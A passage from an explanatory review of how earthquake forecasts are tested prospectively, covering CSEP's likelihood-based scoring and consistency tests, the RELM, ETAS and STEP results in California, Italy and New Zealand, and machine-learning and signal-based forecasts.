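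The choice of score is less well protected against hindsight. Werner and colleagues added a new version of one test because the original was uninformative. Strader and colleagues made the original test two-sided, whereas RELM had rejected only forecasts that scored too low. CSEP keeps old forecasts partly so that researchers can apply new tests to them. This is valuable, but if researchers choose a test after seeing the earthquakes, that choice is retrospective, even though the forecast was made in advance.

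### From testing centres to portable experiments

SCEC's *Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, an early description of the project, argued that research on predictability lacked facilities for controlled experiments with criteria set in advance. The California testing centre opened on 1 September 2007 and took over RELM's 19 five-year models along with two one-day models. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018) reported four centres on four continents, and *Preface to the Focus Section on the Collaboratory* (Michael and Werner, 2018) counted more than 400 models and model versions under test. Forecast periods at the California centre ranged from 30 minutes to five years, according to *Recent Achievements of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Liukis, Werner and colleagues).

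CSEP has since begun to move away from central testing centres. *Modernizing Earthquake Forecasts Testing and Experimentation* describes a "Floating Experiment", which packages the rules, data and computing environment as source code in an open repository. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it with the program floatCSEP. CSEP also has a shared software library of its standard tests, pyCSEP.

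Portable experiments make results easier to reproduce, but reproducing a result does not show that the forecast was made before the earthquakes. A testing centre could confirm the date because it held the forecast or ran the model itself. If modellers run their own experiments, the repository must reliably record when they deposit each version.

### The log-likelihood

Most of CSEP's tests use a single score. Let λ be the number of earthquakes a forecaster expects in a cell and ω the number that occur. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, the probability of observing ω earthquakes is

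λ^ω e^(−λ) / ω!

If the cells are also independent of one another, the probability of the whole outcome is the product of these terms over all cells. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum:

L = Σ (−λ + ω ln λ − ln ω!)

This is the Poisson log-likelihood, which is higher when the forecast gave the observed outcome a higher probability. The first term lowers the score for every earthquake the forecaster expects, and the second raises it for expecting more earthquakes in the cells where they occurred. The third is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when two forecasts are compared.

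Suppose a forecaster expects 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 earthquakes in three cells, and one earthquake occurs in each of the first two. A rival forecaster also expects one earthquake in total, but spreads it evenly across the three cells.

| Cell | Expected | Observed | Forecaster's score | Uniform forecast's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 + ln 0.5 = −1.193 | −1.432 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.3 + ln 0.3 = −1.504 | −1.432 |
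| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.333 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2 | −2.897 | −3.197 |

The forecaster's score is 0.30 higher. Divided by the two earthquakes, that is an information gain of 0.15 per event. Since e^0.15 is about 1.16, her forecast gave the outcome about 16% more probability per earthquake.

Werner and colleagues calculated how far real forecasts are from a perfect one. Ten target earthquakes struck Italy between 1998 and 2002. A perfect forecast, made with hindsight, would set the expected number of earthquakes to one in each bin where one occurred and to zero everywhere else. Each earthquake would contribute −1 + ln 1 = −1, for a total of −10. The actual forecasts typically scored around −100. That is nine points lower per earthquake, so the perfect forecast made the outcome about 8,000 (e⁹) times more probable per earthquake.

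Logarithmic scoring also puts no limit on the penalty for overconfidence. Italy's reference hazard model gave zero probability to earthquakes above local magnitude 6.25 in one cell in western Sicily. A magnitude 6.39 earthquake had struck that cell in January 1968 and killed several hundred people. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's score for that decade was minus infinity, however well it did elsewhere.

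### Consistency with the data

To judge whether a score of −2.897 is suspiciously low, testers assume the forecast is correct, simulate many earthquake catalogues from it, and compare the observed score with the scores of the simulated catalogues. CSEP's consistency tests apply this method to different parts of a forecast.

| Test | What testers compare | Forecast total rescaled to the observed total? |
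|---|---|---|
| Number (N) | Number of earthquakes | No |
| Likelihood (L) | Score over all bins | No |
| Conditional likelihood (CL) | Score over all bins | Yes |
| Space (S) | Score of the map, with all magnitudes combined | Yes |
| Magnitude (M) | Score of the magnitudes, with all places combined | Yes |

The number test needs no simulation if the counts are Poisson. With one earthquake expected, the chance of two or more is

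1 − e^(−1) − e^(−1) = 0.264

so two earthquakes are no reason to reject the forecast. Four would be, because the chance of four or more is about 1.9%, below the 2.5% allowed at each end of a two-sided test.

Passing the number test is weak evidence for a forecast when there are few earthquakes. Suppose a forecast expects ten earthquakes but the true average is 15. The test rejects the forecast only if at least 18 occur, which happens about 25% of the time. This probability of rejecting a wrong forecast is called the power of the test. Here it is low enough that a forecast a third too low would usually pass.

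A one-sided likelihood test can also pass a forecast that predicts far too many earthquakes. If a forecast predicts ten earthquakes spread evenly over 1,000 cells, λ is 0.01 in each cell. A simulated catalogue with ten earthquakes in different cells scores −10 + 10 ln 0.01, or about −56. If only two earthquakes occur, the score is about −19. The forecast would pass because this is much better than a typical simulated score, even though it predicted five times as many earthquakes as occurred. The number test would reject it, since the forecast gives only a 0.3% chance of two or fewer earthquakes. Strader and colleagues use the two-sided likelihood test and find that it mostly repeats the result of the number test.

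Werner and colleagues therefore prefer the conditional test, which considers only simulated catalogues with the observed number of earthquakes. In the three-cell example, two earthquakes can be arranged in six ways. The observed arrangement, with one earthquake in each of the first two cells, has a probability of 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30, the highest of the six, so the forecast easily passes. If both earthquakes had struck the third cell, the probability would have been 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, the lowest of the six, and a one-sided test at the 5% level would have rejected the forecast.

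For the Italian earthquakes of 1998 to 2002, one of the 12 forecasts failed the original likelihood test and four failed the conditional one. The four included the reference hazard model, which had passed the original test partly because it forecast more earthquakes than occurred.

The space test was the most useful for diagnosing problems with these forecasts. Three of the four that failed were asperity likelihood models, which assume that large earthquakes are more likely where the Gutenberg–Richter slope b is low, because a low b may indicate high stress. In about half of the region, two of them forecast about 10⁻⁸ earthquakes per cell, compared with about 10⁻³ in a uniform forecast. When a magnitude 5.4 earthquake struck one of these near-zero cells north of Sicily, they lost about ln(10⁵) = 11.5 points relative to the uniform forecast. Making up that loss would take five earthquakes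 in cells where their forecast rate was ten times the uniform rate. Seven of the ten earthquakes occurred in cells where the models' rates were above the uniform rate, but the gains were too small to offset the loss. The result is strong evidence against near-zero rates in quiet areas, but much weaker evidence against the assumption that large earthquakes are more likely where b is low.

The magnitude test was almost useless over ordinary test periods. It rejected none of the 12 forecasts in any period from five to 57 years, because nearly all of them used similar versions of the Gutenberg–Richter law. Four did fail over 106 years, mainly because they predicted too few of the largest earthquakes, but the older magnitudes are less certain.

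Running several tests also raises the risk of rejecting a good forecast. In 2010, CSEP rejected any forecast that failed one or more tests at the 5% level. A correct forecast facing three independent tests would fail at least one 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Werner and colleagues propose a joint threshold for the whole set and recommend reporting p-values instead of just pass or fail.

### Better than a rival

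Consistency tests cannot show which of two forecasts is better. In the three-cell example, the uniform forecast also passes the number and conditional tests, although it scored lower. A forecast with an excellent map of where earthquakes occur may fail because its expected total is slightly wrong, while a vaguer forecast passes every test. Schorlemmer, Gerstenberger and colleagues (2007), in *Earthquake Likelihood Model Testing*, therefore planned two separate evaluations for RELM, one testing consistency with the data and one comparing every pair of models.

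Testers first compared forecasts using the likelihood ratio test, or R-test, which Jackson had described in 1995. They calculate the difference between two forecasts' log-likelihoods, then simulate catalogues from one forecast to see how large the difference should be if that forecast were correct. If the observed difference is too unfavourable to that forecast, they reject it. They then repeat the test with catalogues simulated from the other forecast.

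An R-test can reject both of the forecasts it compares. Molchan (2011), in *On the Testing of Seismicity Models*, gives an example with two forecasts that differ in only two cells. One puts 1.9% of earthquakes in the first cell and 0.1% in the second, and the other does the reverse. Suppose 300 earthquakes occur, including three in each of these cells. The first forecast implies 5.7 and 0.3, and the second implies the reverse, so the test rejects each in favour of the other. Testers in New Zealand had already seen this happen in practice. Rejecting a forecast in an R-test therefore shows that the data do not fit it, but does not establish that its rival is better.

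CSEP later adopted a paired comparison, the T-test. For each earthquake, testers take the logarithm of the rate that forecast A gave to its bin and subtract the logarithm of forecast B's rate. They average these differences and correct for the forecasts' different totals:

gain per earthquake = average of (ln λ_A − ln λ_B) − (N_A − N_B)/N

Here N_A and N_B are the total numbers of earthquakes expected under A and B, and N is the number observed. A Student's t-test then compares the gain with its variation from one earthquake to the next.

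In the three-cell example, the totals are equal and the differences are 0.405 for the first earthquake and −0.105 for the second. Their average is the gain of 0.15. A t-test on two such different values gives a p-value of about 0.66, so the better score could easily be luck.

The t-test assumes that the average gain is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful with only a handful of earthquakes. For such cases CSEP also uses the W-test, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test of the median gain, which requires only that the gains be symmetrically distributed. The W-test cannot reject a forecast at the 5% level with fewer than five earthquakes. Even if forecast A did better on all four earthquakes, that would happen by chance one time in 16, or 6%, if the two forecasts were equally good.

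### When counts vary too much

CSEP's original consistency tests assume Poisson counts, whose variance equals their mean. Werner and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 five-year periods in Italy between 1907 and 2006. The periods averaged 8.55 earthquakes of local magnitude about 5 or more, with a variance of 23.73, almost three times the mean. Four of the 20 counts, rather than the expected one, fell outside the range that should contain 95% of them. Even a forecast with the right long-term average would therefore fail the number test too often.

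A negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter for extra variation, fits the Italian counts better than a Poisson distribution. Werner and colleagues used it to repeat the number test for five separate decades, in which 15, 18, 13, 8 and 23 earthquakes occurred. All six forecasts without the magnitude error passed in every decade, whereas none of them had passed in all five under the Poisson assumption.

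However, the wider range also makes it easier for bad forecasts to pass. One of the six forecasts, based on the relative intensity method, gave a far lower number of earthquakes than the others. It failed the Poisson test in four of the five decades but passed the negative binomial test in all five. Over 57 years it failed both. The negative binomial test also used a variance estimated from the same earthquakes that were used to test the forecasts, so it was bound to be easier to pass.

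Werner and colleagues conclude that Poisson p-values are usually good approximations and mislead mainly in borderline cases. Strader and colleagues keep the Poisson assumption for California because, with aftershocks removed, the negative binomial distribution fitted the earthquakes there only slightly better. Removing aftershocks is less suitable for forecasts used during an earthquake sequence, when people want to know about the aftershocks.

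A better way to test a short-term model such as ETAS is to simulate thousands of catalogues from it, in which some earthquakes set off long sequences and most do not. Testers then compare the number, locations, magnitudes and likelihood of the observed earthquakes with those in the simulated catalogues. They don't have to assume a Poisson distribution or independent cells, because the simulations contain whatever clustering the model predicts. Savran and others developed these tests in 2020, and pyCSEP now includes them. Brehmer and colleagues point out that the tests only check whether a model is consistent with the observed earthquakes and do not compare models.

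### When cells are too small

RELM's grid was so fine that almost every bin had no earthquakes and the rest had one or two. Molchan argues that the likelihood test therefore can't reject some wrong forecasts, even with unlimited data. When no bin has more than one earthquake, the conditional score depends only on the average logarithm of the forecast rate where earthquakes occurred, so the test won't reject a wrong forecast that happens to give the right average.

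In the extreme case of a uniform forecast, every arrangement of earthquakes in separate cells gets the same score, whether the earthquakes are spread evenly or all in the west. Using two large cells, west and east, would make the error obvious. If 20 earthquakes all struck the western half, a uniform forecast would have given that outcome a probability of 0.5²⁰, about one in a million.

Molchan shows that the area skill score, which Zechar and Jordan proposed for alarm functions, has the same weakness as the likelihood test. Fine cells also make the results depend more heavily on the assumption that cells are independent, which he considers doubtful. He recommends larger cells, chosen for physical reasons, or a direct measure of the distance between the forecast and observed distributions, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Large cells, however, hide whether a forecast is right about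 individual faults. Brehmer and colleagues encourage testing at several resolutions, following work on statistical power by Asim and others (2023).

The problem is less serious when forecasts are compared with each other. In the example with all 20 earthquakes in the west, a second forecast that placed all the expected earthquakes there would have twice the uniform forecast's rate in each western cell. Its log-likelihood would be higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, per earthquake, even on a very fine grid. The likelihood score can therefore identify the better map, provided that someone has submitted one.

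### What remains without the Poisson assumption

Brehmer and colleagues show that the score itself does not need Poisson counts, even though seismologists derived it from them. They write it as a penalty, where lower is better, and leave out the term that is the same for all forecasts:

S = x − y ln x

Here x is the expected number and y the observed number. If the true average of y is μ, the average penalty is x − μ ln x. Its derivative, 1 − μ/x, is zero when x = μ, so a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating the true average, however the counts are distributed. She has no reason to exaggerate, as she would under the parimutuel score. The critics' point about Poisson counts therefore applies to the p-values of the consistency tests, but the information gain is still a valid measure.

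According to Brehmer and colleagues, the T-test estimates the variance of the gain incorrectly, and they know of no setting in which its p-values are correct. They recommend the Diebold–Mariano test instead, which divides the average daily difference in score by a standard error that allows for correlation between days. To check it, they built two equally good forecasts by taking two existing models and randomly assigning one to each forecast every day. In 400 repetitions, the p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for equally good forecasts. When the researchers compared either forecast with a better model, the test detected the difference every time.

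They applied these methods to five models that forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in Italy over the next seven days. The data covered 8,993 cells and 5,514 daily forecasts between April 2005 and May 2020.

| Model | Type | Average penalty | LM's gain per earthquake over this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRWA | Weighted average of LM, FCM and LG | 2.69 | −0.053 |
| LM | ETAS | 2.71 | 0 |
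| SMA | Weighted average of LM, FCM and LG | 2.73 | 0.061 |
| FCM | ETAS | 2.80 | 0.253 |
| LG | Short-term clustering model (STEP) | 3.02 | 0.925 |

The difference between the top two is small enough to be luck (p = 0.12), and LM's lead over SMA, the average that Italy's operational system uses, is even less certain (p = 0.27). LG is clearly worse than all the others. The weekly forecasts overlap, so each earthquake counts up to seven times, and the total of 1,834 represents only about 262 separate earthquakes. The test accounts for this overlap by allowing for correlation over six days, but aftershock sequences last longer than that, so some of the p-values may still be too low.

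This test was also not fully prospective. The three basic models date from 2010 or earlier, but after the data begin, and LRWA dates from 2023, after the data end. Marzocchi, one of the researchers, helped develop both LM and LRWA. The code is public and the data are available on request, so others can check the ranking.

The researchers then examined calibration, or whether earthquakes occur as often as forecast. The same forecast value rarely recurs, so they sorted the values from lowest to highest and pooled neighbouring values wherever a higher forecast had a lower average outcome. This gives a curve of observed against expected numbers without anyone having to choose the groups.

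LM's results were mostly within the range expected from chance, although no earthquakes occurred where it forecast fewer than about 3 in a million. Results for FCM, LG and SMA often fell outside that range. Apart from FCM, which frequently issued extremely low forecasts, the models tended to overestimate the number of earthquakes where their forecasts were low and underestimate it where they were high. A warning system that used their highest forecasts without correction would underestimate the danger during the most active periods.

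A model can also fail by being unable to tell dangerous places and times from safe ones, which the researchers call poor discrimination. They divide the average penalty into three parts:

penalty = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the penalty of a constant forecast equal to the overall average, so it is the same for every model. Multiplying all of LM's forecasts by four increases its miscalibration but leaves its discrimination unchanged, because their order stays the same. LG's main weakness was discrimination. It did well in quiet periods and did worst during the central Italian earthquake sequences of 2009 and 2016. But when the researchers added up the forecasts for the whole country, LG's problem appeared to be mostly miscalibration, so a model's main weakness can depend on the size of the area being scored.

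The ranking also depends on the score. With squared error, (x − y)², LM came first instead of LRWA. Brehmer and colleagues explain the difference with a decision threshold like the one in Molchan's loss formula, the cost of a precaution divided by its benefit per earthquake. Squared error gives equal weight to equal ranges of this threshold, so high values dominate. The Poisson score gives as much weight to thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.001 as to those between 0.1 and 1. They consider the Poisson score more relevant because expected numbers of damaging earthquakes are tiny, so useful thresholds must be tiny too. Each of the five models was best for some range of thresholds, so even LG could be the right choice for some users.

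## What have the prospective experiments found?

The oldest results come from the five-year RELM test in California. *Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) test of earthquake forecasts* (Lee, Turcotte and colleagues, 2011) describes it as the first competitive evaluation of forecasts of future earthquakes. From January 2006 to the end of 2010, 31 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more struck the test region, according to *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013). Zechar and colleagues count 17 forecasts in the test, while Strader and colleagues count 19.

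### Why a map of small earthquakes won

*First results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models experiment* (Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) reported preliminary results in which most of the forecasts were consistent with the earthquakes up to that point. At the end of the experiment, a map by Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, known as HKJ, ranked first whether or not the testers counted aftershocks.

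HKJ is a smoothed-seismicity model. Its makers spread each earthquake of magnitude 2 or more recorded in California since 1981 over the surrounding area, then added up the results to make a map. They spread earthquakes less where they were dense and more where they were sparse, so the map is sharper in the dense areas. Other forecasters smoothed earthquakes above magnitude 5 or 5.5 from longer periods, or calculated earthquake rates from the slip on known faults or the slow deformation of the ground.

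Small earthquakes are probably useful because there are so many of them. With a Gutenberg–Richter slope of 1, there are about 900 earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more for each one of magnitude 4.95 or more, so the small ones show in far more detail where the crust is active. They also reveal active places away from the major faults.

But small earthquakes can be a poor guide to the largest ones. The magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, which struck Baja California in April 2010, fell just outside a zone where HKJ's rates were high. UCERF2, the official hazard model of the United States Geological Survey, gave that location a higher rate. Strader and colleagues also note that HKJ's catalogue has too few small earthquakes on the San Andreas fault to suggest a large one, although geological evidence does suggest one. Most of RELM's target earthquakes were near magnitude 5, so HKJ's victory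 is weak evidence about which map is better for magnitude 8.

### Did the ranking last?

Strader and colleagues tested the mainshock forecasts for another five years. California had 12 mainshocks in that time, down from 17 in the first five years. Eleven RELM forecasts, including HKJ, predicted significantly too many mainshocks, up from four. HKJ passed the location test in both periods. It also scored higher than UCERF2 in both, but with only 12 earthquakes the second lead was not statistically significant.

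The asperity likelihood model failed the location test in both periods, as related models had in Italy. Over the whole decade, it scored best of all the forecasts at eight of the 29 earthquakes and worst at eleven.

Rhoades and others tried to improve on HKJ, the RELM winner. They built 16 hybrids by multiplying HKJ's rates by a factor that depended on one or more of the other forecasts, and they fitted this factor to the RELM earthquakes. Five hybrids scored significantly better than HKJ on those same earthquakes, even after a penalty for the extra fitted parameters. Adding a map of ground deformation in southern California gave a gain of more than 0.5 per earthquake.

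These results did not hold up on new data. In *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022) tested the hybrids on 40 earthquakes from 2011 to 2020 and found none significantly better than HKJ. The southern California hybrids were fitted to a five-year period with 22 target earthquakes, including El Mayor–Cucapah, so they forecast 44 for the next decade. Only 13 or 16 occurred, depending on where the boundary of the test region is drawn.

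In that decade, HKJ overestimated the number of earthquakes and failed the location test. Three earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or 5.6 in a single cell near Hawthorne, Nevada, on one day in December 2016 lowered its score by about 20 points. Bayona and colleagues then introduced a score that counts only whether a cell had any earthquakes. This reduced the loss in the Hawthorne cell to about six points, but HKJ still failed the location test, even though it had been the best available forecast for 15 years.

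### How ETAS works

HKJ gives the same rates every day, so it cannot respond to yesterday's earthquake. ETAS can, because it adds the effect of every past earthquake to a background map. At time t and place x its rate is

rate = μ(x) + Σ K · 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) · (t − tᵢ + c)^(−p) · f(x − xᵢ)

The background rate is μ. The sum runs over all past earthquakes, where earthquake i had magnitude Mᵢ and struck at time tᵢ and place xᵢ. If α is 1, a magnitude 6 earthquake triggers ten times as many earthquakes as a magnitude 5. The exponent p is usually close to 1, so each earthquake's effect fades roughly in inverse proportion to the time since it struck. The function f spreads that effect over the surrounding area. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the model, and modellers estimate K and c from past earthquakes.

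In standard ETAS, the magnitude of a new earthquake follows the Gutenberg–Richter law regardless of the size of the earthquake that triggered it. A small earthquake can therefore trigger a larger one, although it rarely does. Because every earthquake in ETAS is a possible foreshock, the model does not require a special signal to identify foreshocks.

Short-term earthquake probability (STEP) models use the same laws of aftershock decay and magnitude. They can adjust the expected number of aftershocks as data from a sequence come in. Agencies in Italy and New Zealand use both types of model for public forecasts.

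### Eleven years of next-day forecasts in California

The most extensive test of such models ran from 1 August 2007 to 30 August 2018. CSEP's computers automatically produced 51,625 forecasts from 27 models, each issued at midnight for the next 24 hours. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) scored the forecasts against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. It focused on the 21 models that covered this magnitude range, because the other six forecast only the much rarer earthquakes above 4.95.

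Only two of the 21 models passed the Poisson test of how many earthquakes would occur, but 20 passed the negative binomial test, which allows for more variation between periods. One ETAS version forecast 678 earthquakes, and 579 occurred. This was almost four standard deviations below the forecast under the Poisson assumption, but within the range accepted by the negative binomial test. A model that forecast about 44% too many earthquakes also passed the negative binomial test, so passing it is weak evidence that a model has the right rate.

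An earlier preprint, *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, reported that about a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes observed. The published article puts the share at about 95%. Both describe the same experiment and the same 597 earthquakes, so the change must come from how the researchers analysed or summarised the results. Freezing the forecasts did not prevent this change because nobody had fixed in advance how the results would be judged.

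Fifteen of the 21 models forecast locations consistent with the observations. Early versions of ETAS and STEP failed, ETAS because it spread its forecasts too widely and STEP because it concentrated them in too few cells. Models whose smoothing adapted to the local density of earthquakes did better. All the models passed CSEP's usual test of magnitudes and 20 passed a second one, which is unsurprising because most of them use the Gutenberg–Richter law.

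The experiment also revealed a probable programming error. One of the six models for larger earthquakes produced a rate about 4,600 times its published rate. Bayona and colleagues recommend reviewing the code of that model and of a related model, which was the only one to fail the negative binomial test.

The models performed worst on the days of large earthquakes, when forecasts mattered most. They all forecast too few earthquakes for the days of the magnitude 6.5 Ferndale earthquake, El Mayor–Cucapah and the magnitude 6.8 Mendocino earthquake. A forecast issued at midnight cannot include the aftershocks of an earthquake that strikes that afternoon, and none of the models had given the mainshocks a high probability. After El Mayor–Cucapah, the forecasts stayed too low for about two days. In the two weeks after the other earthquakes, more than 80% of the available models were consistent with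 the daily counts.

### How much skill is there?

Bayona and colleagues measured the value of daily updates by comparing the models with HKJ. They calculated each model's information gain per active cell (a cell with at least one earthquake). The last column below converts this logarithmic gain into the average factor by which a model gave the outcome a higher probability than HKJ did.

| Period | Earthquakes | Leading model | Gain over HKJ | Factor |
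|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2007–Jan 2009 | 69 | STEP | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Jan 2009–Sep 2010 | 214 | STEP and an early ETAS | 5.85 | 350 |
| Sep 2010–Jul 2012 | 72 | STEPJAVA, a new version of STEP | 2.12 | 8 |
| Jul–Oct 2012 | 27 | STEP | 0.81 (not significant) | 2 |
| Jan 2013–Jul 2016 | 131 | ETAS combined with a non-parametric model | 4.16 | 64 |
| Oct 2016–Aug 2018 | 38 | ETAS with a changing background rate | 1.91 | 7 |

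STEPJAVA covered a smaller region than the other models, so its row counts only the earthquakes there. The largest gain came in the period that included the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake and its many aftershocks. ETAS and STEP raised their rates after that earthquake, while HKJ's stayed the same. Much of the measured skill therefore comes from modeling how aftershocks cluster, and that clustering also let Luen and Stark's trivial rule pass a significance test.

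The models have real skill, but they seldom give a large earthquake a high probability. California averaged about 0.15 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more per day during the experiment. Suppose a model forecasts ten for tomorrow, nearly 70 times the average. With a Gutenberg–Richter slope of 1, one in a thousand of those earthquakes would reach magnitude 6.95, so the chance of an earthquake that large tomorrow is only about 1%.

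Newer models generally did better than older ones after 2013. The clearest comparison is between two ETAS versions that differed only in how they smoothed earthquake locations. The newer one smoothed more finely and did significantly better between January 2013 and July 2016. Other improvements are harder to attribute to model design, because later modellers also had better earthquake data.

Including smaller earthquakes helped a little. An ETAS version based on earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above scored 0.30 higher per active cell than one that started at magnitude 3, which means it gave the outcome about 35% more probability per active cell. It is unclear whether this gain could be luck. In the preprint's *Supplementary material*, the researchers call such gains insignificant because the p-values are below 0.05, but p-values that low would normally make them significant.

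The choice between ETAS and STEP is also unsettled. Newer ETAS versions were among the leaders from 2013 in Bayona and colleagues' comparison. But *Evaluation of ETAS and STEP Forecasting Models for California Seismicity* (Ward, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used different measures on one-day forecasts for 2013 to 2017 and found STEP slightly better on most of those measures. The evidence that clustering models beat a fixed map is much stronger than the evidence that any one clustering model is best.

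### UCERF3-ETAS and the problem of swarms

The Geological Survey's more elaborate model, UCERF3-ETAS, adds known faults and elastic rebound to ETAS. Elastic rebound is the idea that a fault is less likely to slip again soon after a large earthquake because the stress has dropped. UCERF3-ETAS takes so much computing that the Survey has run it only on demand, after notable earthquakes.

In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) produced the daily forecasts the model would have issued from August 2008 to August 2018. For each day, they simulated 100,000 possible catalogues of earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. The forecast number of earthquakes was generally consistent with the number observed, including during the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence. UCERF3-ETAS also had a positive information gain over older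 CSEP models in most periods.

Its main weakness was swarms, which are bursts of earthquakes without a single dominant mainshock. Fluid moving underground can drive a swarm, and the aftershock laws in ETAS do not describe how such a swarm develops. In *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts* (Serafini, Werner and colleagues, 2025), the model's daily earthquake counts were mostly consistent with observations, except during a 2014 swarm near Sheldon, Nevada. In the 2026 comparison, its gain over models with a non-parametric component (one that does not assume a fixed formula) fell to zero or below during swarms.

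The CSEP models had an extra disadvantage in this comparison because their developers had to submit them before the earthquakes, while UCERF3-ETAS was run afterwards, when its developers already knew what had happened that decade. The comparison also doesn't show how much the fault information contributed, because UCERF3-ETAS differs from the CSEP models in other ways. Running UCERF3-ETAS with and without faults on the same future earthquakes would be a better test.

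### Italy and New Zealand

In Italy, forecasts from the operational models have agreed well overall with observed earthquakes over about a decade, but they were less accurate for two major sequences. In 2012, the STEP model put the earthquakes of the Emilia sequence in too small an area. In 2016 and 2017, the models underestimated the number of earthquakes around Amatrice and Norcia, probably because the catalogue missed many small earthquakes just after the largest ones, which left the models with too little data. Seismologists quickly applied an empirical correction, which improved the public forecasts.

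In New Zealand, the ETAS forecast was consistent with the total number of earthquakes in the six months after the magnitude 7.1 Darfield earthquake of September 2010. That period included the magnitude 6.2 earthquake that devastated Christchurch. But both ETAS and STEP forecast significantly too many earthquakes for the three months after the magnitude 7.8 Kaikōura earthquake of 2016. Part of the error in ETAS came from a mismatch between magnitude scales. The New Zealand testing centre was not processing forecasts in real time during the Kaikōura sequence, so it ran the one-day models later.

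A model fitted to the average aftershock sequence will be wrong about unusual ones. California's magnitude 6.0 South Napa earthquake had no aftershocks of magnitude 3.95 or more, while the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake had more than the models forecast.

The best map of long-term rates also differs between countries. Between 2014 and 2021, maps based on adaptive smoothing of small earthquakes did best in California and Italy. In New Zealand, the best was GEAR1, a global model that also uses measurements of ground deformation. Deformation data may therefore still be useful elsewhere, even though the Californian hybrids failed.

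### China's official annual predictions

China's seismological authorities have issued official predictions for much longer than CSEP has existed, and they do not restrict themselves to earthquake catalogues. As Luen and Stark describe, Shi, Liu and Zhang scored the annual predictions for 1990 to 1998 with the R-score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Random guessing scores about 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. But the R-score counts every cell equally, so a forecaster can earn a good score just by knowing where earthquakes usually occur. Suppose 20 of the 3,743 cells have an earthquake each year, and half of these are always among the same 300 active cells. Someone who marks those 300 every year gets ten hits and 290 false alarms, so

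R = 10/20 − 290/3,723 = 0.42

without knowing anything about the coming year.

Shi, Liu and Zhang compared the official predictions with two kinds of random guess. The first gave every cell an equal chance of being chosen, and the second gave a higher chance to cells with more past earthquakes. The second is harder to beat because it already reflects where earthquakes usually occur. They also removed aftershocks from the catalogue, so clustering could do little to improve the predictions' results.

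### Machine learning

Neural point processes replace the fixed formulas of ETAS with a neural network that learns from past earthquakes how the earthquake rate should change. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) introduces a benchmark for these models and identifies serious flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers had tested the networks on Japanese earthquakes from 1990 to 2020 but left out November 2010 to December 2011 as an outlier, which removed the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake and most of its aftershocks. A public forecast needs to cover such events.

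The earlier benchmark also divided the catalogue into month-long segments that began seven days apart. Neighbouring segments overlap by about three weeks, so if one is used for training and the next for testing, much of the test data is also in the training data. The new benchmark uses Californian catalogues from 1971 to 2021 and includes ETAS, which the earlier comparisons had omitted. None of the five neural models tested outperformed ETAS.

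Machine learning may do better with more data. A deep-learning model trained on more than 10,000 earthquakes from southern California catalogues forecast the timing of earthquakes more accurately than a version of ETAS that ignores location. This comparison used past data. Bayona and colleagues would like to see prospective comparisons between statistical models and others, including neural point processes.

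A real-time trial in China was a more widely reported success. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and their colleagues described 30 weekly forecasts by a program that used electromagnetic and acoustic signals from ground stations. They reported that the program predicted 14 earthquakes to within about 320 km, missed one and raised eight false alarms, and that it was right 70% of the time.

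The program made its predictions in advance, but those figures do not show that it beat chance. It raised 22 alarms in 30 weeks, and a circle with a radius of 320 km is larger than Italy. In an active region, a forecaster who named the same busy area every week might also have succeeded often. To judge the program, we would need to know how many of the 15 earthquakes that forecaster would have caught. Comparing the program with ETAS, which forecasts from recent earthquakes, would be a harder test because it would show whether the electromagnetic and acoustic signals added any predictive information beyond the earthquake record.

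### Failed the test, or never took it

The RELM forecasts drew on past earthquakes, fault slip, ground deformation and computer simulations. The next-day models in California relied on earthquake catalogues. No forecast in either experiment used radon, well levels, electrical signals, animal behaviour or disturbances in the ionosphere.

Pattern informatics, by contrast, was tested, because its developers submitted a map in advance. Between 2011 and 2020, the models that included this map were particularly poor at forecasting where earthquakes would strike. Bayona and colleagues regard this as evidence against the idea that large earthquakes tend to strike where the rate of small ones has fluctuated strongly. The evidence on ground deformation is less clear. A forecast based on it was statistically as informative as HKJ in southern California, but with only 13 target earthquakes, the test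 could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

CSEP's results provide no evidence on whether radon or well levels help predict earthquakes. A developer could test such a signal in CSEP by submitting two forecasts, one from ordinary ETAS and one that raises the ETAS rate whenever the signal appears and lowers it slightly at other times. The difference between their scores would measure how much the signal improves the forecast.

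The farmer's well shows how this would work. Earthquakes were eight times as frequent as average in the weeks after a fall of more than 20 cm, and 0.63 times as frequent in all other weeks. Four of the ten earthquakes came in the first group, so the gain over a constant rate is

0.4 × ln 8 + 0.6 × ln 0.63 = 0.56 per earthquake

That would be a respectable result on new earthquakes. But if the four hits were aftershocks, ETAS would already have forecast a higher rate for those weeks, and most of the gain would disappear.

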